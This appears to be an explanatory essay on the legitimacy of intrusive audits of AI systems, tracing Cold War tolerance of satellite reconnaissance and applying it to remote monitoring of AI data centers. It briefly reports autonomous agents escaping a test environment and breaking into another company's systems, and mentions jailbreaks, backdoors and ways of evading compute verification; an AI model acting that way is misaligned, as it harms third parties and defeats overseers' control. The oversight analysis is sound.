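# Legitimacy and Acceptance of Intrusive Audit and Inspection of AI Systems

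## What inspecting an AI system involves, and what it means to accept it

Inspecting an AI system means having someone outside the organization that controls it examine the model, or the chips, buildings and working practices behind it. The inspector can be a foreign government checking compliance with a treaty, a regulator enforcing a law, or a private evaluator working under contract, and the inspected party can be a state or a firm. External access is any means by which the outsider gets information, from viewing satellite photographs to working inside the company. Developers keep much of the information relevant to safety confidential, often for good reasons, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies that check their own work. Governments that signed an agreement about AI would have the same reason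 to be skeptical of one another.

### What there is to inspect

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than one year behind the best. Most such models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and they hold what the model has learned. A thief who copies the weights and can find enough chips to run them therefore effectively has the model.

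Developers set the weights in a training run, in which software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training, called post-training, then refines the result for particular uses. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

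The chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, counts a cluster of nearby buildings as one AI data center if it has a common owner or operator and runs hardware specialized for AI. The largest in its records in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the city of San Diego's average power draw at about 800 megawatts.

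An outsider might want to check the size of a training run. A treaty or statute could set a ceiling in FLOP, because pre-training compute is sometimes a usable proxy for the risk from the finished model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use such a ceiling as one of their example goals, but they treat it as a stand-in for better measures that the field does not yet have. Pre-training compute has also become a less reliable proxy, since recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

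An outsider may separately check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice develop a weapon. Several developers could not confidently rule out that ability before they released recent models. Evaluators look for such capabilities by giving the model tasks. Their results are of little use unless the model they tested is the one the developer actually uses, so Scher and Thiergart make the authenticity of evaluations a goal in its own right.

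A developer may also have promised to filter harmful requests, protect its weights from theft, or hold back a model that crosses some threshold. Testing the public product cannot establish whether the developer keeps these promises, because part of the risk lies in security practices, internal decisions and models that the company uses only in-house. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the organization as a whole. They also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterizes a system or the organization that runs it.

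### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

An early classification, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), covers ten methods for detecting two violations of an agreement, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, and sorts them by whose cooperation each one needs. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need that state's permission. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need rules that bind the hardware manufacturers.

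Wasil and colleagues call the first five "national technical means", which stretches a term that in arms control usually refers to a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites, that check a treaty without anyone entering the other state's territory. The classification is still useful to a negotiator because it separates what remains possible after a refusal from what does not. It is less useful for model testing, since they leave required model evaluations to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts by instrument instead, into functions built into chips, external devices that oversee chips, and people. A third ordering, by depth, bears most directly on what an inspected party will tolerate.

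Observation from outside is the shallowest form of inspection. Satellite images, building permits and thermal images show where a large data center is and roughly how much power it can use. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These sources don't show what the data center's chips are computing, and a single site may run many unrelated jobs at once.

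Declared records, such as chip inventories, training logs and written safety policies, contain only what the inspected party chooses to include, and it can leave out a great deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program under the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on voluntary information sharing, until defectors exposed the program.

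Records become more useful when an inspector can test them against a physical limit. Scher and Thiergart describe one such method, compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the inspector confirms parts of it, for instance by rerunning some declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which offer 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the inspector can confirm 6 million and a forbidden run would need 2 million, the remaining 1.2 million are not enough. The argument fails if the operator can spread the run over several sites, or if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 1 million.

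Reports from chips make inspectors less dependent on the operator's word. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from hardware or software about what it is or what it has run. To attest to its location, a chip answers queries from servers around the world and signs the answers with a private key. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. These reports can show where a chip is or whether it has joined too large a cluster, but they don't cover older chips that lack the mechanism. They also depend on protecting the key, since anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

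The fourth form gives the outsider access to the model itself. Evaluators who can only query a model, which they call black-box access, see how it responds to the questions they think to ask but not the internal workings that produced the responses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input.

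White-box access, which means examining the weights and the training pipeline, reveals how the model computes its answers and what went into making it, but it misses other models the developer may hold and what its staff do with them. Writers disagree about the meaning of "grey-box access", which falls between black-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access* uses the term for a limited view of the model's internal states, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without any of the internals. An inspection agreement that promised grey-box access without defining it would therefore invite disputes.

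Deeper access to a model does not always help an auditor learn more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's view of the model, number of queries and computing power. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another, but extra queries and computing power mattered more for measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people. Both results come from small models trained for the study, so they are only a loose guide to frontier systems.

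Inspectors who visit a site can check physical facts, such as the number and type of chips in a hall, and interview staff, but they miss whatever the host changes before they arrive or after they leave. This is a particular problem for software, which a developer can change or hide far faster than it can move hardware. Stationing inspectors at a site permanently lets them observe it during those periods too. Under START I, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, inspectors kept a round-the-clock watch at certain facilities and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an independent evaluator with ongoing, employee-like access inside a company. A permanent presence reveals how practice changes from day to day, but it misses work at sites where nobody is posted and may make the evaluator less independent.

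Intrusiveness is how far monitoring reaches into what the inspected party controls, and how much it can reveal beyond the matter being checked. These usually increase together, but not always. An inspector who may only count chips enters the building but learns little about the models, while an evaluator who examines weights remotely may learn a great deal without entering. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices but had only narrow access to the evidence. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could pursue only seven questions settled in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

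### Acceptance, consent and legitimacy

Tacit acceptance means tolerating a practice without formally agreeing to it. The inspected party does not resist or seriously protest. Consent means expressly agreeing to inspection, on stated terms, in a treaty, a contract or a public commitment. Philosophers have often used "consent" more loosely. John Locke, for example, held that people could bind themselves to obey a state's laws by tacit as well as express consent. The narrower meaning is better for inspection, because a party that merely tolerates a practice has not set limits on it or promised to keep tolerating it.

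An inspector's authority is legitimate in the normative sense if it is justified, and in the descriptive sense if people believe that it is. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives the usual form of this distinction for international bodies, in which an institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe that it has. Inspectors claim a narrower right, which is to request access and have that request treated as a reason to comply. Buchanan and Keohane's idea of a content-independent reason still applies well to them. If an inspectorate is legitimate, a company has reason to open a server room on request even when it thinks that particular request is pointless.

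Neither acceptance nor consent is enough to make an authority legitimate in the normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains how political philosophers distinguish authority that is merely effective, because enough people acquiesce in its claims, from authority that has the right it claims. A firm may admit auditors out of self-interest, because its government customers insist on it, but that does not give the auditors a right to inspect. Buchanan and Keohane also reject the view that the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights.

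The owner of a large data center has no practical way to stop a commercial satellite from photographing the cooling equipment on its roof, from which Epoch AI can infer the power of the machines below. The owner's silence is therefore very weak evidence that it accepts the inspection. Cold War reconnaissance satellites raise the same doubt on a larger scale. A similar problem arises in the formation of customary international law. Draft wording from the International Law Commission, in a United Nations record, allows a failure to react over time to serve as evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. By that standard, a state that does not know about an intrusion has not accepted it, and the same is probably true of a state that knows but is powerless.

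Russia's conduct under New START, a later nuclear arms treaty with the United States, is the opposite case. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Both sides paused the visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, while stating that it would keep to the numerical limits on weapons. President Putin's main stated reason was Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether the inspectors had kept within their powers. How much an old agreement binds a state after relations collapse is open to dispute. But Russia refused access even though it had agreed to the inspections, they were reciprocal and they had an agreed purpose, which is about as strong as the case for access gets between rivals.

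### Rival states and private firms

New START had a joint commission for disputes, but it decided by consensus, so Russia could not be outvoted when it refused inspections. The United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Rival states ordinarily have no authority above them that can force one to admit the other's inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in many countries, cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. It reports to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each hold a veto.

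A firm, by contrast, operates under a government that can require access by law and penalize a refusal. Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of momentum toward mandatory audits and related assessments. The wording of these laws limits what they cover. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

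Scher and Thiergart note that many of the instruments on their list serve in both settings, and under a treaty between states, inspectors would in practice enter privately owned buildings. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's data centers, the US government could pass a law requiring American companies to admit Chinese inspectors, but nobody could pass a law requiring the US government to admit them.

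## How satellite reconnaissance came to be tolerated

The United States had the same problem with the Soviet Union in the 1950s. It wanted to know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, and no higher authority could make Moscow allow inspections. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and walked out of a summit over it. But in 1972 it promised in writing not to interfere with American spy satellites, which had been photographing Soviet territory for twelve years. The Soviet Union had never formally agreed to the photography, and for a time had tried to get the United Nations to outlaw it.

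### Closed airspace, 1944–1960

In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation, whose first article recognizes that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, for political reasons, but it held to the principle from the start and often complained about overflights. Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, trace the strength of the Soviet objection to June 1941, when the German air force devastated the Soviet one with the help of photographs its planes had taken before the invasion. Soviet leaders saw a foreign aircraft with a camera as a possible first stage of an attack.

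In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries open their skies to each other's photographic aircraft. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" plan as an espionage plot. The offer was reciprocal on paper, but the Soviet Union was a closed society with military weaknesses to hide, and it had much less to learn from flying over the United States than the Americans had to learn from flying over it. (A treaty of 1992 revived both the name and the idea.)

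The Americans then went ahead without permission. They sent camera balloons across Soviet territory at high altitude, which brought protests from Moscow and embarrassed Eisenhower. They also built the U-2, an aircraft that its designers expected to fly too high for Soviet defenses to detect or reach. Soviet radar tracked the flights from the beginning, in 1956, but for almost four years Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach them. Moscow protested. Eisenhower paused the flights several times but always resumed them, because knowing so little about Soviet weapons troubled him more than provoking the Soviet Union did.

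After a U-2 flight over the Soviet Union on April 9, 1960, President Eisenhower wanted to stop the flights until after a four-power summit in Paris. CIA officials asked for one more. Bad weather delayed it until May 1, the last day he had allowed, and a Soviet missile brought the plane down. The Soviet Union captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and recovered the camera and its film.

Washington first claimed that the plane had strayed over the border, then admitted that the flights were deliberate policy. The admission seems to have angered Khrushchev at least as much as the flight. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960), he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the United States must condemn the flights, punish those responsible and withdraw its threat to continue them. He said his government would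 lose the respect of the Soviet people if he negotiated in Paris while American planes flew over Moscow. He did not object to all spying, and told de Gaulle that governments had legal ways to gather intelligence, such as ambassadors' reports. Eisenhower promised to end the flights but would not apologize, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet foreign minister then took the complaint to the UN Security Council (1960).

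Explanations of how satellite reconnaissance came to be tolerated usually start with a remark Khrushchev made during the quarrel in Paris. In Sislin and Caddell's account, de Gaulle said that Soviet satellites were crossing France every day without his permission. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about flights with a man aboard, and that whatever "doesn't have men in it doesn't bother me". Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. Vernon Walters, an American officer who was in the room, remembered the exchange differently. In *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974), he describes Khrushchev raising both hands and swearing that the satellite then passing over France carried no cameras. In that version, Khrushchev denied spying but gave no one permission to spy. According to a 1964 State Department memo, Khrushchev offered in Paris to let American satellites take as many pictures as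 they wanted, which supports the more permissive version. He probably did say something of the kind, but it was an aside in an argument about aircraft, and two years later his diplomats were asking for a ban on satellite spying.

### Sputnik and the first film from orbit

No treaty governed orbit the way the Chicago Convention governed airspace. According to *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, engineers at RAND, a research organization then working for the US Army Air Forces, listed strategic reconnaissance among the uses of a satellite in 1946, before the U-2 existed. By the mid-1950s American officials were planning how to present a satellite to the world. They decided to launch it as part of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which involved scientists from more than 60 countries, and to emphasize science and international cooperation.

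The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, on October 4, 1957, and it passed over dozens of countries without their permission. The American public was alarmed, and Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, imagined the Soviets dropping bombs from space. Eisenhower's officials were calmer. At a meeting four days after the launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles observed with satisfaction that Sputnik had established the international character of orbital space. Others there agreed that free use of orbit would give the United States far more information than it would give the Soviet Union.

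Lawyers had yet to agree on where sovereign airspace ended and free outer space began, with proposals ranging from an altitude of 12 miles to infinity. One Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik did not fly over other countries, because the earth turned beneath it. This argument was convenient for the Soviet Union in 1957 and would soon be just as convenient for the United States.

CORONA, the first successful American photographic satellite, dropped its film to earth in a capsule. A cargo plane caught the capsule in midair on August 19, 1960, and Moscow did not protest. The next day, the *New York Times* reported the catch on its front page, beside the news that a Soviet court had sentenced Powers. The public account of the launch did not mention photographs of the Soviet Union, so readers could not have known that the two stories were connected.

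### The Soviet attempt at a ban

By 1962 both the United States and the Soviet Union had photographic satellites. Sislin and Caddell write that neither significantly protested the other's by then, but this dates the truce a little too early. That year the Soviet Union introduced a draft declaration of principles for outer space in a UN committee, and a United Nations record shows that it did so again on September 10 before the full committee on outer space. According to *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a press report of April 1963, one clause held that gathering intelligence by satellite was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in the conquest of outer space". In that clause, the Soviet Union objected to spying by satellite but not to satellites passing overhead.

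The United States responded mostly by saying little. *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, a 1962 policy paper, explains why. If the United States openly challenged the Soviet Union on the subject, Soviet leaders would feel compelled "for reasons of prestige" to react very strongly. The paper therefore advises officials to speak of "observation of the earth" and avoid the word "reconnaissance". If pressed, they could point out that a Soviet cosmonaut, Gherman Titov, had also observed the earth from orbit. They should brief allies on the program in person, one government at a time, and leave no documents behind. They should not seek a vote on the legality of satellite reconnaissance in any international body unless they were confident of winning, and the drafters doubted they would win at the UN.

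The policy called for only partial secrecy. Its drafters rejected covert launches and public denials, partly because these would undermine the American claim that the satellites were lawful. The United States had recently sponsored a UN resolution declaring outer space free for all states to use, and it now registered its launches with the UN without identifying the purpose of each military launch. The drafters also thought the Soviet Union might be able to attack satellites by 1963, and they hoped that general acceptance of the satellites would make such an attack politically damaging for the Soviets.

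The Soviet position during these months was inconsistent. In July 1963 Khrushchev told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that Soviet satellites could photograph the whole United States, and that he assumed American satellites were doing the same to the Soviet Union. In September his ambassador at the UN was still asking for a ban. Late that year the Soviet delegates dropped the demand, and on December 13 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that did not mention reconnaissance.

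American officials had several explanations for this. The State Department had thought in the summer that the nuclear test ban talks and the breach between Moscow and Beijing improved the chances of agreement on space law. *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a top-secret memo of January 21, emphasized the Soviet Union's new experience with its own satellites, including the many recoverable ones it had launched in the previous year, some with cameras. The memo concluded that Soviet leaders were ready "for the moment to live with" satellite reconnaissance, in part because they had no feasible way to stop it. As far as American officials could tell, most countries outside the Soviet bloc accepted space reconnaissance and were indifferent to the politics.

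### Keeping it tacit

The CIA's *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964) records a discussion that June about making this tolerance more formal. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed an international organization to store photographs from US and Soviet satellites. Each country would still run its own satellites and would probably decide which photographs to hand over. The CIA objected that the Soviet Union had not endorsed satellite reconnaissance and might exploit any US disclosure of the American program. It considered the existing tacit acceptance satisfactory and better than risking a hostile reply. Those at the meeting still agreed that some steps toward public acceptance, and possibly legal legitimacy, would be desirable.

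Asking for consent risked a refusal, which would have left the United States worse off than if it had not asked. The Soviet Union had its own reason to leave things vague. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested in 1964 that Moscow might be withholding recognition to use as a bargaining chip.

Two years later the CIA's view had largely prevailed. In the State Department's *Political Aspects of Disclosure of Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* (1966), officials described a "wide tacit acceptance" of observation from space and saw their task as preserving it. According to the paper, the Soviet Union had muted its challenge but had neither withdrawn it nor consented to the American satellites, which it still called illegal and a form of espionage. The Soviet press had never printed Khrushchev's friendlier remarks, and after his fall in October 1964 his successors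 did not repeat them, even informally. The officials also expected other countries to worry more once they learned how much the satellites could see.

Under the second article of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", so no state could extend its airspace upward to cover a satellite's path. The treaty neither permits nor forbids photographing the ground, so it left open whether satellites could do so.

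In May 1972, the two countries signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In each, the parties undertook "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The two countries had now consented to being monitored, but only on narrow terms. The promise not to interfere covered only the checking of these agreements, and only by means consistent with generally recognized principles of international law, so a U-2 flight over Soviet territory would not have been protected. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change how it already built or overhauled its weapons.

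Neither text contains the word "satellite". In 1972 the Nixon administration considered admitting that it had photographic satellites but decided against it, and some officials worried that public recognition would disturb the Soviet Union. President Carter first officially acknowledged the satellites on October 1, 1978, six years after the two governments had agreed to a treaty protecting their use. According to the National Security Archive (2007), a research group that publishes declassified records, he did so because he needed to persuade Americans that their government could check Soviet compliance with arms agreements.

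### Which explanations fit the record

Writers on the period have offered at least seven reasons why the Soviet Union changed its attitude: the satellites carried no crew, no settled rule governed orbit, the Soviet Union had set the precedent, both sides gained, neither could stop the other, the pictures lacked detail, and official silence saved face. The United States used several forms of reconnaissance in these years, so they can be compared.

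| Method | Crew aboard | In sovereign airspace | Soviet equivalent over the US | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera balloons, 1950s | No | Yes | No | Protests |
| U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1956–60 | Yes | Yes | No | Protests, then a missile |
| Aircraft over Cuba, from 1962 | Yes | Yes (Cuba's) | No | Warnings of a clash |
| Satellites, 1960–63 | No | No | From about 1962 | Silence, then a campaign for a ban |
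| Satellites, from late 1963 | No | No | Yes | Muted complaints |

Khrushchev's remark in Paris suggests a general indifference to unmanned machines, but his government had not been indifferent to the balloons, so the lack of a crew was not enough to make a camera acceptable. It did help in another way, because with a satellite there could be no prisoner, confession or public trial, which had made the U-2 affair so hard to keep quiet.

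The absence of a rule for orbit is an explanation that fits better. It distinguishes satellites from every other case in the table. The Soviet Union could invoke an existing prohibition against aircraft, but had to seek a new one at the UN against satellites. Sislin and Caddell give considerable weight to this and to the Soviet Union's early difficulty in tracking American satellites. But states could still have filled the gap in the law with a prohibition. The Soviet campaign for one won some sympathy among nonaligned countries, according to RAND's *Space Technology and National Security* (1965). It might have succeeded if Moscow had kept it up.

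Sputnik partly explains why the Soviet campaign opposed spying rather than satellites themselves. The Soviet Union had flown over other countries first, so it could hardly claim that an American satellite violated its territory. But Sputnik carried no camera, so it set no precedent for reconnaissance. The Soviet Union set that precedent when it began taking its own pictures, and the timing of the change in its diplomacy supports the American view in 1964 that this mattered. The effect of the new satellites is harder to separate from that of the test-ban thaw, since both came within about a year.

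Sislin and Caddell put mutual benefit first among their explanations. They argue that both governments believed they had more to gain than to lose from free access to space, and that these two governments set the norms. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the arrangement the "reconnaissance satellite regime" and thought it was important to keeping relations between the two countries stable, although he wrote before many of the records were public. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, the reasoning is that a country has less need to strike first if it can see its rival preparing for war, and less hope of surprise if it knows it is being watched. RAND's lecture also reports Khrushchev telling Spaak that some arms agreements could do without inspectors on the ground because satellites could do the checking, which was an advantage for a government that disliked foreign inspectors.

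The United States and the Soviet Union never benefited equally from satellite reconnaissance. In 1957 American officials expected their side to gain more, and they were probably right. Open Skies had also offered something to both sides, but the Soviet Union refused it in 1955, when it lost very little by refusing. By 1963 it was already using satellites to photograph the United States, and an effective ban would have deprived it of those pictures.

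Soviet inability to stop the satellites mattered at first, as the January 1964 memo acknowledged, but it explains little on its own, because the Soviet Union could not stop the U-2 before 1960 either and protested anyway. That inability also lessened after the Soviet Union began testing a satellite that could destroy other satellites in 1968, yet it still signed the 1972 agreements. Its later restraint is fairly good evidence of acceptance under the International Law Commission's standard for silence, because it could always react at the UN and had done so for two years.

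The limited detail in early satellite pictures probably made reconnaissance easier to tolerate at first, without being essential later. In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that Soviet satellite pictures showed airfields, factories and even parked planes, but not what the planes were for or what the factories made. He said it was always possible to conceal essential information. CORONA's cameras in the mid-1960s could make out objects 10 to 20 feet across. A second American satellite, GAMBIT, was already taking sharper pictures by then, but the tolerance survived.

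After the missile crisis of October 1962, American aircraft kept photographing Cuba, where Soviet forces remained. *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5* lists these flights among the humiliations that Thompson believed the Soviet military felt. In May 1964 Khrushchev warned the journalist Drew Pearson that the two countries would clash if the flights continued, and added that the United States could get what it wanted from satellites. He offered to exchange pictures with President Johnson. American officials did not think satellites were an adequate substitute and planned to explain why. Khrushchev was therefore prepared to recommend satellites, which revealed less, to end the flights. But Washington also acknowledged the flights openly, and they crossed the territory of a Soviet ally, so resentment of the extra detail cannot fully explain his objection.

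The American documents strongly support the explanation that official silence made satellite reconnaissance tolerable, and their writers planned for that silence from 1962 onward. The U-2 crisis of May 1960 also supports it. Moscow had put up with U-2 flights for almost four years, protesting but still negotiating, and the rupture came after the flights became public and Washington declared them its policy. Khrushchev did speak about satellites several times, but to foreigners, and Soviet newspapers did not report it. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, was less direct. In July 1966, according to *Brezhnev's Reference to Reconnaissance Satellites* (1966), an internal memo of the National Reconnaissance Office, he dismissed talk of all-seeing American spy satellites as fables for simpletons who did not know what satellites the Soviet Union had. Soviet toleration continued after Carter ended the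 American silence in 1978. By then the 1972 agreements protected the practice, as silence had before.

These explanations reduce to five conditions. First, no settled rule forbade the practice, and the party most likely to object had already done something similar. Second, both sides gained from it and would lose something if it stopped. Third, the watched government could not easily prevent it. Fourth, that government could still hide what mattered most. Fifth, nobody forced it to take a public position. The first two conditions look closest to necessary, since every method that lacked both drew protests or stronger reactions, while the last three mattered most before 1972. Nobody can show from a single case involving two governments that all five are needed for the same result, and any comparison with AI has to start from that uncertainty.

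### After the superpowers' monopoly

Under the arrangement of the 1960s, two governments kept their pictures secret. That began to change in 1972, when the United States launched Landsat, a civilian satellite for studying the earth's surface. Countries without satellites now had to think about foreigners surveying their crops and minerals. UN negotiations went on for years, and *Peaceful uses of outer space* (United Nations, 1979) records that a legal subcommittee was still working on principles at the end of the decade. Several developing countries wanted states to have the right to approve the sensing of their territory, or at least the release of the results.

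The UN's main statement on satellite observation is the set of principles on remote sensing that the General Assembly adopted in December 1986. They do not require the consent of the observed state. To compensate for the lack of a veto, they let that state ask for consultations and entitle it to buy the data about its own territory on reasonable terms and without discrimination. The principles are not binding, and they do not cover military reconnaissance. They apply only to sensing for natural resources, land use and the environment, the kind of observation that worries governments least.

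In April of the same year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities tried to keep it quiet, but news organizations broadcast pictures of the site from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, treats this as the end of governments' monopoly on satellite imagery. By 2018, 38 countries had satellites for intelligence or remote sensing, and 666 such satellites were in orbit. States adapted by hiding their activities from satellites. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India reportedly avoided preparations that satellites could easily detect and kept its workers out of sight when American satellites passed over, about every three days.

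Daily coverage makes that kind of concealment much harder, and Wilson thinks it could make the satellites less welcome. The United States and Russia have enough weapons to retaliate even if their arsenals are observed. China and other states with fewer weapons may depend on moving and hiding them, and could see constant observation as a threat to their ability to retaliate. They might respond with decoys, false images or jamming. Daily coverage would weaken two of the five conditions, because a state that could no longer hide its most important weapons would also have less to gain from being watched.

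Disputes over commercial satellites have also tested the tolerance of reconnaissance in 2026. The Chinese company MizarVision published AI-enhanced satellite images of American bases in the Middle East during the Iran war, and US intelligence reportedly believes that Iranian forces used them to pick targets. The American company Planet Labs restricted access to its own images of the region, reportedly at the US government's request. Russian officials have warned that Western commercial satellites could become targets if they help Ukraine, and the United States has said it would respond to an attack.

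The old arrangement offers little guidance here, because CORONA's film came down in a capsule, which was useful for counting missile sites but much too slow for following troops as they moved. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, argues that the law should look at what a commercial service does and for whom. An archive picture that documents a destroyed hospital is different from a rapid, selective report on where an air-defense battery is parked, even if both come from the same satellite. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may treat a satellite as a military objective only if the satellite makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. That test is demanding, but a state that believes a satellite is guiding missiles onto its soldiers will apply the test itself and may well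 decide that the satellite meets it.

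## Whether AI can be watched from outside in the same way

In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. Aditya Sinha, a policy writer, objected in The New Indian Express that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from anywhere. Sinha also cited the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because instruments could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but could not detect underground ones.

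The hope that AI monitoring will follow the path of satellites rests on an argument from analogy:

1. The Soviet Union came to tolerate American reconnaissance satellites because certain conditions held. No settled rule forbade them, and it had satellites of its own. Both sides gained, neither could easily stop the other, the most important secrets stayed hidden, and nobody had to take a public position.
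2. The same conditions hold for remote monitoring of AI.
3. Therefore states can come to tolerate remote monitoring of AI too.

The conclusion follows only if those conditions were enough to produce toleration, and a single case cannot establish that. It is easier to examine whether the conditions hold for AI, and the answer differs between satellites, hacking and reports from chips. The conclusion is also only about toleration, and a state may tolerate a method of monitoring because it reveals too little to matter.

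### Satellites and power data

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset illustrates what an outsider can learn without anyone's permission. In early December 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the dataset covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

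Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside most AI data centers. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and use product specifications to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They divide this by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting, to get the power of the computing hardware. They then divide that by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

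Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. The New Carlisle site has the most power, but Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has more computing capacity. Measured in Nvidia H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses, Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.1 million chips and New Carlisle has that of 818,000.

The same method works on a Chinese site, a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing hardware at 170 megawatts and its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2. The analysts judged which buildings were running from the colored traces that moving fans leave in satellite images, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. They also used company disclosures and a local government's announcement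 that one building was complete.

A government that disliked this scrutiny could therefore reduce it without interfering with satellites, by telling companies and local officials to publish less. It could also favor buildings that reveal less from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

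None of this evidence shows what the chips are computing. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Training a model and using one are no easier to tell apart. In Sinha's example, a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

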